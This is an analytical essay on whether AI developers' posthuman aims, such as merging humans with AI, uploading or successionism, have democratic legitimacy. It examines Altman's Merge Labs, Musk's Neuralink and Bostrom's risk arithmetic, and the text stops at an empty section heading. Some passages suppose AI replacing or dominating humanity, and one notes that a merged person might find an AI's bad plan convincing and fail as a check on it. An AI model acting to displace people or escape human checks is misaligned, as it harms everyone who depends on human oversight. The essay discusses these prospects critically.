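# Democratic legitimacy when AI developers want a posthuman future that the public rejects

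## What posthuman goals are, and what democratic legitimacy requires

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go far beyond present human limits of body, mind and lifespan. For most of the twentieth century it interested a few biologists, philosophers and science-fiction writers. Some people who lead or fund the development of artificial intelligence (AI) now hold this view. Some of them, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, have publicly discussed people merging with machines or machines succeeding people. In surveys, majorities oppose several of these futures, though not everything transhumanists want.

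Company leaders often want things that the public does not, and this is usually not a problem because people who dislike a product don't have to buy it. The disagreement becomes a question of democratic legitimacy (roughly, of who gave someone the right to decide) when what the leaders want would also happen to people who reject it. This is true of only some transhumanist aims.

### Five aims

| Aim | What would change | Could one person adopt it alone? | Could others avoid its effects? |
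|---|---|---|---|
| Longer healthy life | People age slowly or not at all | Yes, given a treatment and the money for it | Mostly; pensions, jobs and inheritance shift if many people do it |
| Human enhancement | A healthy person's body or brain exceeds normal ability | An adult could; a child altered before birth has no choice | In part; rivals feel pressure to follow |
| Merger | A human mind and an AI work as one | Yes, but only with a supplier's continuing help | Less and less, if merged people outperform the rest |
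| Mind uploading | A person's mind runs on a computer | In principle | Hardly, if uploads become numerous |
| Replacement by machines | AI takes humanity's place | No | No |

A posthumanist goal is one that, if achieved, would leave the future largely to beings that are no longer human in the present sense, whether altered people, uploads or machines. Longer life does not qualify by itself, because a healthy 150-year-old would still be human. Enhancement means changing a healthy body or brain to exceed normal ability, and it qualifies only when the changes are so extreme that the person is no longer human in that sense. One person's enhancement can also affect others. If a memory drug became common among law students, a student could still refuse it, but she would fall in the class ranking.

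Merger usually involves a brain-computer interface, a device that links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. An adult can agree to an implant, but part of the merged mind would then presumably run on a company's machines, under terms the company could change, so even a volunteer would give up some control.

Nobody can yet upload a human mind, but *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) describes how it might be done. Technicians would scan a brain in fine detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it into powerful microscopes. From the scan they would reconstruct the network of neurons and add computational models of each type of neuron. A powerful computer would then run the whole structure. Transhumanists disagree about whether the original person would survive this. A more pressing concern for everyone else is that software is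 easy to copy, and a million copies of one diligent accountant would compete with other accountants for work.

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. It concerns what should happen to everyone, because individuals cannot choose replacement only for themselves.

### From Huxley to Bostrom

The biologist Julian Huxley gave transhumanism its name. In *Transhumanism*, an essay from a 1957 collection, he wrote that the human species "can, if it wishes, transcend itself", and "in its entirety, as humanity". (Bostrom's history dates the passage to a 1927 book, but the essay's reprint credits the 1957 collection.) Huxley wanted better education, more attractive towns, slower population growth and instruction in spiritual techniques, with "man remaining man" throughout, and his programme did not include thinking machines. He also thought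 that humanity was already in charge of its own evolution, like a managing director "appointed without being asked if he wanted it".

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine able to outdo any person at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Such a machine is now called superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that machines would sooner or later handle their own maintenance, reproduction and improvement. Human culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next without human bodies, and the human race would find itself "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Moravec welcomed this prospect. Wright (2026), in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity*, quotes him in 1987 looking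 forward to machines "in whom we can take pride" as descendants. His later book *Robot*, according to *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, also suggests arrangements for a comfortable human life in a fully automated economy.

Between Huxley and Moravec the phrase "man remaining man" has dropped out, and much of the later argument is about whether that matters.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave transhumanism a rough timetable. Engineers already knew that the number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially, and Bostrom recounts that Kurzweil documented similar growth in other technologies. Kurzweil was also one of several writers who gave reasons to think that machines could match human reasoning in the first half of this century. Max More, who first defined transhumanism in its modern sense, co-founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce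 founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make the movement academically respectable. In *Transhumanist values*, Bostrom (2005) posed the movement's central question, whether people should improve the human condition if doing so may require changing the condition of being human, and transhumanists answer yes.

The movement was not hostile to democracy. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), James Hughes argued for a "democratic transhumanism" in which governments would regulate the new technologies for safety and make them available to everyone. The association's founding declaration also calls for forums where people can debate what to do and for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented".

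### The case for going beyond the human

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. The most developed recent argument based on that number is Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Critics compare the race to superintelligence with Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it with risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

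The arithmetic is short. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average. Suppose also that superintelligence, if it goes well, brings medicine good enough to hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching the system carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, the launch raises expected remaining life whenever

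(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. More generally, with yearly death rates m₀ before and m₁ after, and quality of life q₀ before and q₁ after, the launch pays if x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀). The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400. If medicine added only 20 years, it would fall to one in three.

For many settings of Bostrom's fuller model, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause before launching, often for months or a few years, while researchers make the actual system safer. The model counts only people who now exist. Someone who also cares about the generations that extinction would prevent will accept far less risk, and Bostrom leaves that calculation for other work.

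Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for acceleration, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter expects people to quote it in favour of speed even though its calculation works by "assuming away almost all moral and practical problems". The model leaves out everything people care about besides their own remaining years. Someone replying in the thread concedes that the perspective is partial and defends studying one element of ethics at a time.

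The paper's most interesting political point is that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to lose from a late one, so it would be rational for them to want superintelligence sooner than the young and comfortable do. This complicates a simple appeal to the majority, because a healthy majority that votes to wait is partly voting on whether other people die. It also complicates the surgery analogy, because a heart patient decides only for himself, while the decision about superintelligence applies to both the 25-year-old and the 85-year-old, who want different things.

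The other main argument is about liberty. The Transhumanist Declaration claims a moral right, "for those who so wish", to expand their mental and physical powers by technical means. This claim has a respectable precedent in John Stuart Mill's harm principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) summarises it, restricting someone's liberty is illegitimate unless the restriction stops harm to others. Other people's distaste is a poor reason to forbid an adult a drug that sharpens her memory or a treatment that lets her live to 150.

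The argument from death supports better medicine, and superintelligence as a way to get there, but Bostrom says explicitly that it does not depend on uploading. The argument from liberty is strongest where one person can act alone. It is weaker for enhancement that puts pressure on rivals, and weaker still for changes to embryos. It does not support replacement at all, because "those who so wish" would be deciding for those who do not.

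### What makes power legitimate

Philosophers and sociologists use "legitimacy" in two senses. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to Max Weber, a government is legitimate when the people under it believe it has the right to rule. In the normative sense, it is legitimate when it actually has that right. Surveys provide direct evidence of people's beliefs but only indirect evidence of whether a government has the right to rule, because a poll cannot give anyone authority or remove anyone from office.

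Power over people is democratically legitimate, in the normative sense, when those people, or institutions answerable to them, have authorised it and can revoke it. An election authorises a government, courts, parliament and the press hold it to account, and the next election can remove it. John Locke, who made consent the main source of legitimate authority, judged a regime's legitimacy by its continuing performance as well as its founding.

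Posthumanist goals are hardest to reconcile with voters' power to revoke a decision. Voters could not repeal the replacement of humanity, since there would be no voters left, and they might find a general move to uploading nearly as hard to undo. Francis Fukuyama, a prominent critic of transhumanism, worries about an earlier stage, human enhancement. According to Bostrom, Fukuyama holds that liberal democracy depends on an undefined "Factor X" that all humans share and that grounds their equal dignity, and he fears that enhancement could destroy it. Transhumanists deny that better memory or longer life would do so. Even so, changing what citizens are also changes who gets to judge the result. People who have merged with an AI may well be glad they did, but that would not tell us much about whether the people before them had agreed.

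The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The Right to AI* (2025) draws on the democratic theorists Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas to apply a version of this principle to AI, arguing that citizens should be able to deliberate on the objectives of systems that shape their lives. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) sets out why such a say might matter. Nobody can prove which values an AI should follow. The hope is that a political justification can replace the missing philosophical one, because if everyone subject to a set of rules helped make them, the rules are no longer imposed on them.

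The principle needs limits. Taken literally, it would give a man a vote on his neighbour's implant because the sight of it upsets him. Mill's distinction between harm and dislike is one way to exclude such cases. The principle also doesn't specify how much say each person should have, which could range from a hearing to a veto. But when the decision is whether to replace humanity, it clearly covers everyone, including the billions who live outside the few countries where the leading AI companies work and whose votes cannot affect those countries' laws.

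Theorists disagree about whether a good outcome can make up for the lack of a vote. Instrumentalists think democracy is legitimate because it produces good results (Amartya Sen's finding that democracies prevent famines is a standard example), and that a method with better results would have a stronger claim. Joseph Raz's "service conception" is close to this: an authority is legitimate if people who follow its directives do better at what they already have reason to do than they would by their own judgement. A developer who abolished disease could use this to argue that it was legitimate. Proceduralists reply that the fairness of a decision is what obliges the losers to accept it. David Estlund objected that tossing a coin is fair too, and Thomas Christiano answered that only democracy publicly treats people as equals. Many philosophers require some degree of both good results and fair procedure.

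The instrumentalist defence is hard to use for an irreversible project, because anyone relying on it must act on a forecast before the results are known. The same difficulty affects a harder question that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises about climate change and pandemics: can an undemocratic decision be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust, and the democratic process is failing? A developer could claim to meet the first condition by citing the 170,000 deaths a day. The second is much harder to meet, because a single assumption about medicine moves the acceptable risk of killing everyone from 97% to 33%.

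A further test is whether those who use power justify it with reasons that people of different creeds can accept. John Rawls called this public reason, and based it on his view that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable people, can endorse. "Fewer people will die of cancer" is such a reason. "It is our destiny to give birth to higher minds" fails the test because it depends on one contestable doctrine about the purpose of life. So does an opponent's argument that brain implants should be banned because God made man in his own image. Rawls meant the rule mainly for judges, officials and candidates, on constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. Applying it to a chief executive extends his view, though whether there will continue to be human citizens is surely as basic as anything in a constitution.

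Rule by the machines themselves would raise the same problem. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that if citizens cannot follow a superintelligence's reasoning, its reasons are not public in the sense Rawls requires.

### Why a company is a hard case

A private company normally needs customers, investors and lawful conduct, but not a public mandate. The case for requiring one grows as the company's choices begin to govern people. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, argues that those who govern through algorithms can do so properly if they aim at justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and have the authority to govern. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) illustrates the requirement of authority with a bail hearing, where Magistrate Smith is entitled to set the conditions and Joe is not, even though Joe might set better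 ones. *Automatic Authorities* (2024), also by Lazar, argues that the staff of technology companies, a small number of private employees, similarly lack suitable authority to shape the terms on which everyone lives.

One way companies can defend their legitimacy is to say that users agree to the terms and conditions. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) allows this kind of consent some role, but that consent doesn't cover people who never opened an account, who could still lose their jobs or face the end of the human species.

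In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), Abiri uses social media to test whether good performance makes a company's power legitimate. Social media gave people far more access and reach, but it ended in a crisis over why a handful of firms should set the rules of speech. Meta responded with an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions somewhat as a court would. Abiri thinks such a body can help legitimate the way Meta moderates speech, but not Meta's power to do so. In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), Abiri argues that openness has the same limit, because a company can publish careful principles for its AI and still lack any democratic authority to choose them.

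A third answer is that the technology is coming anyway. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds this argument in public essays by the heads of AI companies, which present artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI that matches people across most mental work) as historically and morally inevitable. If AGI were inevitable, it would not matter whether the public authorised it. But the people predicting AGI are also funding it and working to bring it about, so their prediction is weak evidence that nobody could choose otherwise.

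The best answer is probably that companies work under laws that elected legislatures made and can change. On this view, the public has authorised AI development by permitting it. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) builds on this idea, proposing that corporations develop AGI within a framework set by government and with shareholders around the world. This would spread both the gains and some of the control, but people with more money could buy more votes. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that a privately built AGI would by default answer to the chief executive or to the company's governing structure, and that a chief executive with such a system might start to ignore the board. Legal permission confers legitimacy only while the legislature can still withdraw it. It also matters what the legislature thought it was permitting, and a law that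 lets a company sell a chatbot is weak evidence of consent to a posthuman future.

### Belief, purpose and effect

When people judge what a company is doing by its founder's remark about the far future, they can easily combine three separate claims without noticing, and each claim needs its own evidence.

Interviews and essays can establish what a developer believes, if he is candid and has not changed his mind. A developer needs no authorisation to hold a belief. Moravec said in print for years that he expected machines to usurp humanity, and this gave him no power over anyone.

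The evidence for what a company is built to do lies in its charter, its spending, its research programme and the instructions it gives its staff. If a founder hopes to upload his mind but runs a firm that makes accounting software, the hope is his own affair. If the firm spends its money on scanning brains, it is pursuing that hope, and investors, customers and regulators have reason to ask about it.

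The last is about what the products will probably cause, whatever anyone intends. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) describes how rivalry to reach superintelligence first could push developers to cut safety work. Humanity could go extinct that way even if no developer employed a successionist. Effects are what bind other people, so the democratic claim to a say is strongest here, and it applies equally to a developer who finds the idea of a posthuman future repellent.

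Beliefs still matter as evidence about the other two. When the risk of replacement rises, a leader who would regard replacement as a success has one fewer reason to stop.

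## Sam Altman, OpenAI and the plan to merge people with AI

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Unlike Moravec, he has written about machines replacing humanity as something to avoid, and his preferred way to avoid it was for people to merge with the machines. In January 2026 OpenAI invested in a start-up that he had co-founded to build hardware for this. His idea can therefore be traced from a blog post to a funded company, and the company's plans can be compared with what he first proposed.

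### The 2017 essay

Altman began his 2017 essay *The Merge* by saying that people in Silicon Valley often discuss what year humans and machines will merge or, failing that, what year AI or a genetically enhanced species will overtake humans. Most guesses, he wrote, fell between 2025 and 2075. He himself predicted only that it would probably happen sooner than most people think, because computer hardware was improving exponentially and the number of clever people working on AI was also growing exponentially.

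Altman defined merging broadly. People might plug electrodes into their brains, or they might all "become really close friends with a chatbot". The definition was loose enough for him to claim that the merge had begun a few years earlier. In his view, phones already directed what people did and when, social media feeds directed how they felt, and search engines directed what they thought. He called this co-evolution, because people improved the algorithms while the algorithms changed people.

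Altman disliked much of what he offered as evidence that the merge had begun. He wrote that he had been extremely addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to resist, that he could remember having an attention span, and that he was angry and unhappy more often. If this was the first stage of merging, nobody had asked users about it, and Altman himself was resisting it. In a reply that December, *We're not in the merge*, Hudson (2017) doubted that any such merge had started.

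Altman still called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". He thought that superhuman AI was coming unless people destroyed themselves first, since science eventually achieves whatever physics allows. Humans and AI would then be two species that both wanted to be dominant, and such species end up in conflict. If they merged, they would be on one team. Otherwise humanity might turn out to be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main software.)

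This argument is weaker than it looks. It treats the technology as inevitable and assumes that an AI would want to dominate, though that surely depends on how people design and train it. Hudson also noticed that Altman was assuming the machines would want to bring humans with them. An AI strong enough to win the conflict would have no obvious reason to merge with slower humans.

Altman ended by asking the entire world to take the matter much more seriously, warning that worldwide coordination is slow and "we need it for this". This is hard to reconcile with his remark that the process probably cannot be stopped, unless he meant that countries could at least agree on how it should happen.

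Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a hostile essay, quotes Altman telling *The New Yorker* in 2016 that without a merge "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". He called uploading brains to the cloud the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge and said he would love it. According to Truthdig, he signed up with the start-up Nectome in 2018 to have his brain digitised when he dies.

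### What Altman has said since

In 2017 Altman presented merging as the best hope for the species, but by June 2025, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he was treating it as a personal choice. The essay mentions high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces as one of the wonders that might exist by about 2035. He predicted that many people would go on living much as they do now, while "at least some people will probably decide to 'plug in'".

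Altman continued to describe the change as gradual. In 2017 he suggested that people were avoiding the word "singularity" partly because it implies a single moment. In 2025 he used the word in the title of a blog post and wrote that the singularity happens bit by bit.

That August he told reporters that he was interested in setting up a brain-interface company, probably separate from OpenAI. Axios reported in *Sam Altman* (2025) that he wanted "to be able to think something and have ChatGPT respond to it". But he would not sew anything to his brain, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech*, and he thought he might want the device to be "read-only".

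A read-only device carries signals from the brain to the computer and sends nothing back, so the user still gets the answer from a screen or a loudspeaker. It would work like a very good keyboard, but it would not give the user any share in the AI's thinking, and it would bring the "one team" of 2017 hardly any closer.

In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman expects superintelligent AI to be hugely positive for the world and has started to think about what comes after it. None of his remarks in the article concern merging. He may have changed his mind since 2017, or he may just be more careful now that he speaks for a far larger company, and his public statements fit either explanation.

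### Merge Labs

OpenAI announced its investment in Merge Labs on 15 January 2026. The start-up describes itself as a research lab. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the lab's long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience".

It has six co-founders. Mikhail Shapiro is a professor at Caltech who pioneered ways of imaging and controlling cells deep in the body without light. Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman had co-founded Forest Neurotech, a non-profit that built ultrasound brain interfaces. Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig know Altman from Tools for Humanity, which Blania runs and Altman has backed. Tools for Humanity is the company behind the World identity-verification project.

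Merge raised $252 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). OpenAI invested through OpenAI Group PBC, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). This is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. The other investors included Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, a technology billionaire. A source told TechCrunch that OpenAI made the largest single investment and that the round valued Merge at $850 million (*OpenAI invests in Sam Altman's brain computer interface startup Merge Labs*). The *Financial Times* had published the same valuation the previous August, before Merge launched, according to The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race*. If the amount raised and the valuation are both right,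 the new investors together own between 23% and 30% of the company, depending on whether the $850 million includes their money.

OpenAI's published reasons are about products. It wrote that computing advances when people get more direct ways to express what they want, and that brain interfaces will offer a "natural, human-centered way for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI". OpenAI plans to work with Merge on AI models for science, which should speed up research in neuroscience, bioengineering and device design. It also expects AI to help run the finished device by working out what a user intends from limited and noisy signals. The announcement does not mention rival species or AI as a danger from which people need protection.

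Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* gives the most detailed account of the technology, based on interviews with the founders. The article is friendly, and its writer had introduced Altman to Norman in 2024.

Most brain interfaces in development use electrodes. Elon Musk's Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, uses a robot to implant them. The most aggressive electrode designs reach only a few millimetres into the brain, where they detect the nearest neurons. Pushing them deeper risks damaging tissue, and scars can dull the signal over time. Ultrasound can travel many centimetres, through almost the whole brain, and Norman says it can still pick out details about a tenth of a millimetre wide. That is detailed enough for a medical scan, but several times wider than the body of a typical neuron.

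Merge therefore wants to make the neurons easier to detect. The plan has roughly four steps:

1. Something, presumably a gene therapy, carries genetic instructions into the neurons. The founders have not disclosed how this would work.
2. The neurons make proteins that act as "molecular reporters", altering the cell's response to ultrasound according to what the cell is doing.
3. A small ultrasound device picks up the changes. It might at first sit under the skull, on the membrane that covers the brain, and perhaps one day outside the head.
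4. Software translates the signals into an action, such as a question to a chatbot.

Ultrasound may also be able to alter brain activity, which would let the device write to the brain as well as read from it. Shapiro says other researchers are working on this possibility.

Very little of this exists in usable form. Core Memory reports that no current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and that making enough of one for a single adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Blania told the outlet that the work still carried a lot of scientific risk and would probably take many years.

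Merge's known progress since January 2026 fits that description. By about May the company had 32 employees, up from a couple of dozen, according to Built In Vancouver's profile, *Merge Labs*. It was hiring someone to grow neurons in the laboratory and someone to study how the immune system reacts to proteins. The second job concerns the danger that the body might attack brain cells that display a foreign protein. Merge Labs' hiring page describes interfaces that connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes". That spring, BCI Intel's *Merge Ultrasound BCI*, an entry in an anonymous online tracker, listed the device as pre-clinical, with no published human data.

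Constantin (2026) reports in *The pieces are finally in place* that another company, Bridge Neurotech, raised $13.5 million from investors in October to read the brain with ultrasound, without surgery.

### Altman on both sides of the deal

Altman is chief executive of OpenAI and a co-founder of Merge, which OpenAI invested in. OpenAI's announcement lists him as a founder "in a personal capacity". It does not state how much OpenAI invested, who approved the investment or whether Altman took part in the decision.

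His spokesman later said that Altman sits on Merge's board but owns no shares in it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Oninvest relayed in *Some OpenAI shareholders ponder replacing Altman ahead of IPO*. If so, he does not profit directly when Merge becomes more valuable, which removes the most familiar kind of conflict of interest. But his loyalties are still divided, because a director of Merge should want OpenAI's best models on generous terms, while the head of OpenAI should want a good price for them.

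Altman could also favour the project because he believes in it. Conflict-of-interest rules mostly cover financial interests, so a chief executive could steer company funds towards a future he had wanted for ten years without breaking them. There is no evidence about how much Altman's beliefs influenced OpenAI's decision, but belief is a more relevant motive than financial gain for anyone worried about who chose this future.

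When OpenAI's board removed Altman for a few days in November 2023, some directors who voted for this felt that, without proper disclosures, they could not tell how he might gain from deals he struck for the company, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). In March 2024 OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and new board committees. It never published the details of these safeguards, Business Today reported in April 2026.

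In a letter dated 8 May 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman for every conflict-of-interest policy that OpenAI had adopted since 2015 and a briefing on the audit committee that reviews such conflicts. The letter concentrates on Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman had invested $375 million, and does not mention Merge. According to press reports that the committee cites, Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a price that would have raised Helion's value more than sixfold. Some employees reportedly stayed out of the online channel set up to discuss the idea because they feared that their messages would end up in court.

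Six Republican state attorneys general have also urged the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, to investigate claims that Altman pressed OpenAI to invest in companies he partly owned. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reports that they are worried about state pension funds, which could automatically become OpenAI shareholders.

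OpenAI's data agreement with Reddit shows how it has handled a conflict of interest. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a lawyer questioned Altman about his part in negotiating the $200 million agreement while he held a large stake in Reddit. According to GeekWire, Altman answered that the board had asked him to take part because he had the most context. By his account, then, the board knew about the conflict and still wanted him involved. That may have been sensible, but no comparable account of the Merge decision has come out. More may emerge if OpenAI sells shares to the public. It filed confidentially to do so in 2026, and Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expects closer scrutiny of its dealings with companies connected to Altman.

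Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to protect a company's investors from bad deals. Even if OpenAI followed them fully, with independent directors checking the price and Altman staying out of the vote, this would not have given anyone outside the company a say about merging people with AI.

### Merging as protection from AI

Like Altman, Ilya Sutskever has suggested that merging with AI could keep people safe. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build superintelligence using a different technical approach. In the November 2025 podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*, host Dwarkesh Patel asked him how a world full of very powerful AIs could go well.

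Sutskever hoped that the first such systems would care about sentient life. Things could then go well for quite some time, perhaps with a high income for everyone. He was less sure that this would last, because political arrangements stop working over time. One answer would be to give every person an AI that does what they ask. The AI would earn money for its owner, argue for her interests in politics and send her a report, and she would tell it to keep up the good work. Sutskever thought this precarious, because she would no longer be taking part in her own affairs.

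His solution, which he prefaced by saying "I don't like this solution, but it is a solution", was for people to become "part-AI with some kind of Neuralink++". A person would then understand whatever the AI understood and be fully involved in any situation it was in. He also reminded Patel that nobody knows how to build the systems they were discussing.

Sutskever's argument is better than Altman's because it does not depend on a war between species, or even a hostile AI. He worries that obedient machines could look after people so well that people stop mattering, which could happen even if every engineer did a good job. But he also expects less from merger than Altman did. It comes after someone has built AIs that care about people, which is the hard part, and it cannot replace that work.

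It also needs a kind of device that Merge has barely begun to describe. For understanding to pass "wholesale" from an AI to a person, the interface must write to the brain in enormous detail, which Altman's read-only version could not do. A device that could do this would also transmit the AI's mistakes. If the AI had reasoned its way to a bad plan, the person merged with it might find the plan convincing for the same reasons, and would then be a poor check on the AI.

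Altman's version of the merger plan has the biggest problem with timing. If AI and humanity are heading for a conflict and the singularity has already arrived, a device that is many years from working will probably come too late to prevent that conflict. Sutskever guessed that AI able to learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away. He offered merger as a long-run answer after that, which would give engineers more time.

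Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* makes the case with fewer reservations. It rejects strict limits on technology because enforcing them would take unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. It concludes that people will need an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" to keep their collective grasp on the world, and suggests that this may be the next stage of human evolution. But there are options between strict limits and merging with AI. Sutskever himself said that it would help to cap the power of the strongest AI systems somehow, and that superintelligent AIs could be narrow and still useful. A cap might be hard to enforce, but it would not require anyone to change their brain.

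### A product people can refuse, or a changed species

Merge Labs could be an unusually ambitious medical-device company whose products people are free to decline, or the start of an attempt to change what humans are.

Most of what the company has said and done supports the first view. Merge will begin with trials on patients in need. Shapiro says the founders are designing something they would want to use themselves, and Norman speaks of new functions "if people want them". Altman expects many people to carry on as before. A gene therapy for an adult's neurons would not normally pass to her children, so even a very successful Merge would not create a new species in the biological sense. Merging people with AI is also not OpenAI's main purpose. Merge's entire funding round, including other investors' money, equals about 0.03% of OpenAI's value, which The Decoder puts at roughly $850 billion.

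Refusing the product may be easier than giving it up later, though. Surgeons can often remove an electrode, but if Merge uses gene therapy, a customer who switched off the device might have no way to remove the new genetic instructions from her neurons.

The evidence for the second view is mostly about belief. Altman wrote in a 2017 essay that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants", and the company's name repeats the essay's title. Truthdig argues that humans and superintelligence can form one team only if humanity becomes the new species that the superintelligence belongs to. This argument fits Altman's 2016 remarks about uploading better than it fits the essay, in which friendship with a chatbot would also count as a merge.

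Some evidence about the company's purpose does not depend on Altman, however. Blania considers a brain device "equally important as AGI itself". Norman says that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum", with the same technology first returning lost abilities and later adding new ones. So human enhancement is an open long-term aim of Merge Labs. Whether that aim is posthumanist is still speculation, and it does not mean that a company growing neurons in dishes needs a public mandate.

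The case for asking the public gets stronger if the technology works. Bloomberg Law reports that Silicon Valley entrepreneurs and investors anticipate AI so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. The safety argument for merging also implies pressure to accept it. If people must merge to keep a part in running the world, those who refuse will lose their part, so refusing is no longer much like declining a gadget. A job applicant who turned down the implant would be in the same position as the law student who refuses a memory drug. A medical regulator would have asked whether the implant was safe and effective for its users, which leaves out the effect on people who refuse it, such as the applicant.

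## Elon Musk and others who describe machines as humanity's successors

In 2014 Elon Musk posted his worry that humanity might be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, a phrase Altman also used in 2017. Musk, the richest man in the world, runs Tesla and SpaceX, which now owns his AI company xAI. In October 2026 he used the phrase again, this time with the word "success", and several readers concluded that he was ready to see machines replace people. Others in AI have openly defended or rejected replacement, and those who rejected it include some leaders of AI companies.

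### Musk's early warnings

Musk first planned to protect humanity by settling people on Mars, who could carry on if a catastrophe struck the Earth. According to *The Silicon Man*, an essay by Ginevra Davis in Arena, he explained this plan in 2012 to Demis Hassabis, who ran the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis replied that a superintelligent AI whose goal was to destroy humanity could follow people to Mars, which Musk had not considered.

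On 3 August 2014 Musk tweeted, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was unfortunately increasingly probable. Davis points out that a computer does not necessarily delete its bootloader after starting up, although the bootloader has finished its work by then.

The following year Musk argued about AI with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. He described the argument to a jury in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to his testimony, quoted in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page said that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived. Musk called this insane, and Page then called him a "speciesist", someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because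 of that insult.

Musk had good reason to tell the story this way, because he was accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission and the story presents him as the founder who stood up for people. In the version of the quarrel that Scott Alexander repeats in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Musk answered Page's charge by saying, "Well, yes, I am pro-human." But Musk is not the only source for Page's opinion. In Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, Page argues that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds, according to a *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. (The essay dates that conversation to 2017, and Musk dates his to 2015.) Page reportedly also expected people to merge with machines. Musk's and Tegmark's accounts of Page's views are both second-hand.

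### Neuralink's aim and its permission

Musk founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016. In an interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk was still describing Neuralink's goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis" at the 2026 trial. So Neuralink, like Merge Labs, which Altman helped to found, comes with a theory about how people might survive superintelligence.

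Regulators have authorised Neuralink only to test its brain implant on consenting patients, not to sell it to anyone, including healthy people who want to keep up with an AI. The US Food and Drug Administration allowed the first human trial in May 2023. In January 2024 a surgical robot implanted the device in Noland Arbaugh, a man paralysed below the shoulders, who learned to move a cursor and play chess by thinking about the movements. Neuralink reported 12 people with implants in September 2025 and 21 trial participants in January 2026.

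The regulator weighs benefits and risks to the patient. Nobody has asked it whether humans should live in symbiosis with AI, and it has no procedure for answering. The patient has agreed only to test a medical device.

Companies often start with a modest product and hope to build a more ambitious one, and Neuralink's trials would be worth running even if Musk had no interest in superintelligence. But if Neuralink one day offers implants to healthy people, its medical record will show that the implants are safe for users, and Musk could not fairly cite it as evidence that the public had accepted his larger aim.

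### The post of October 2026

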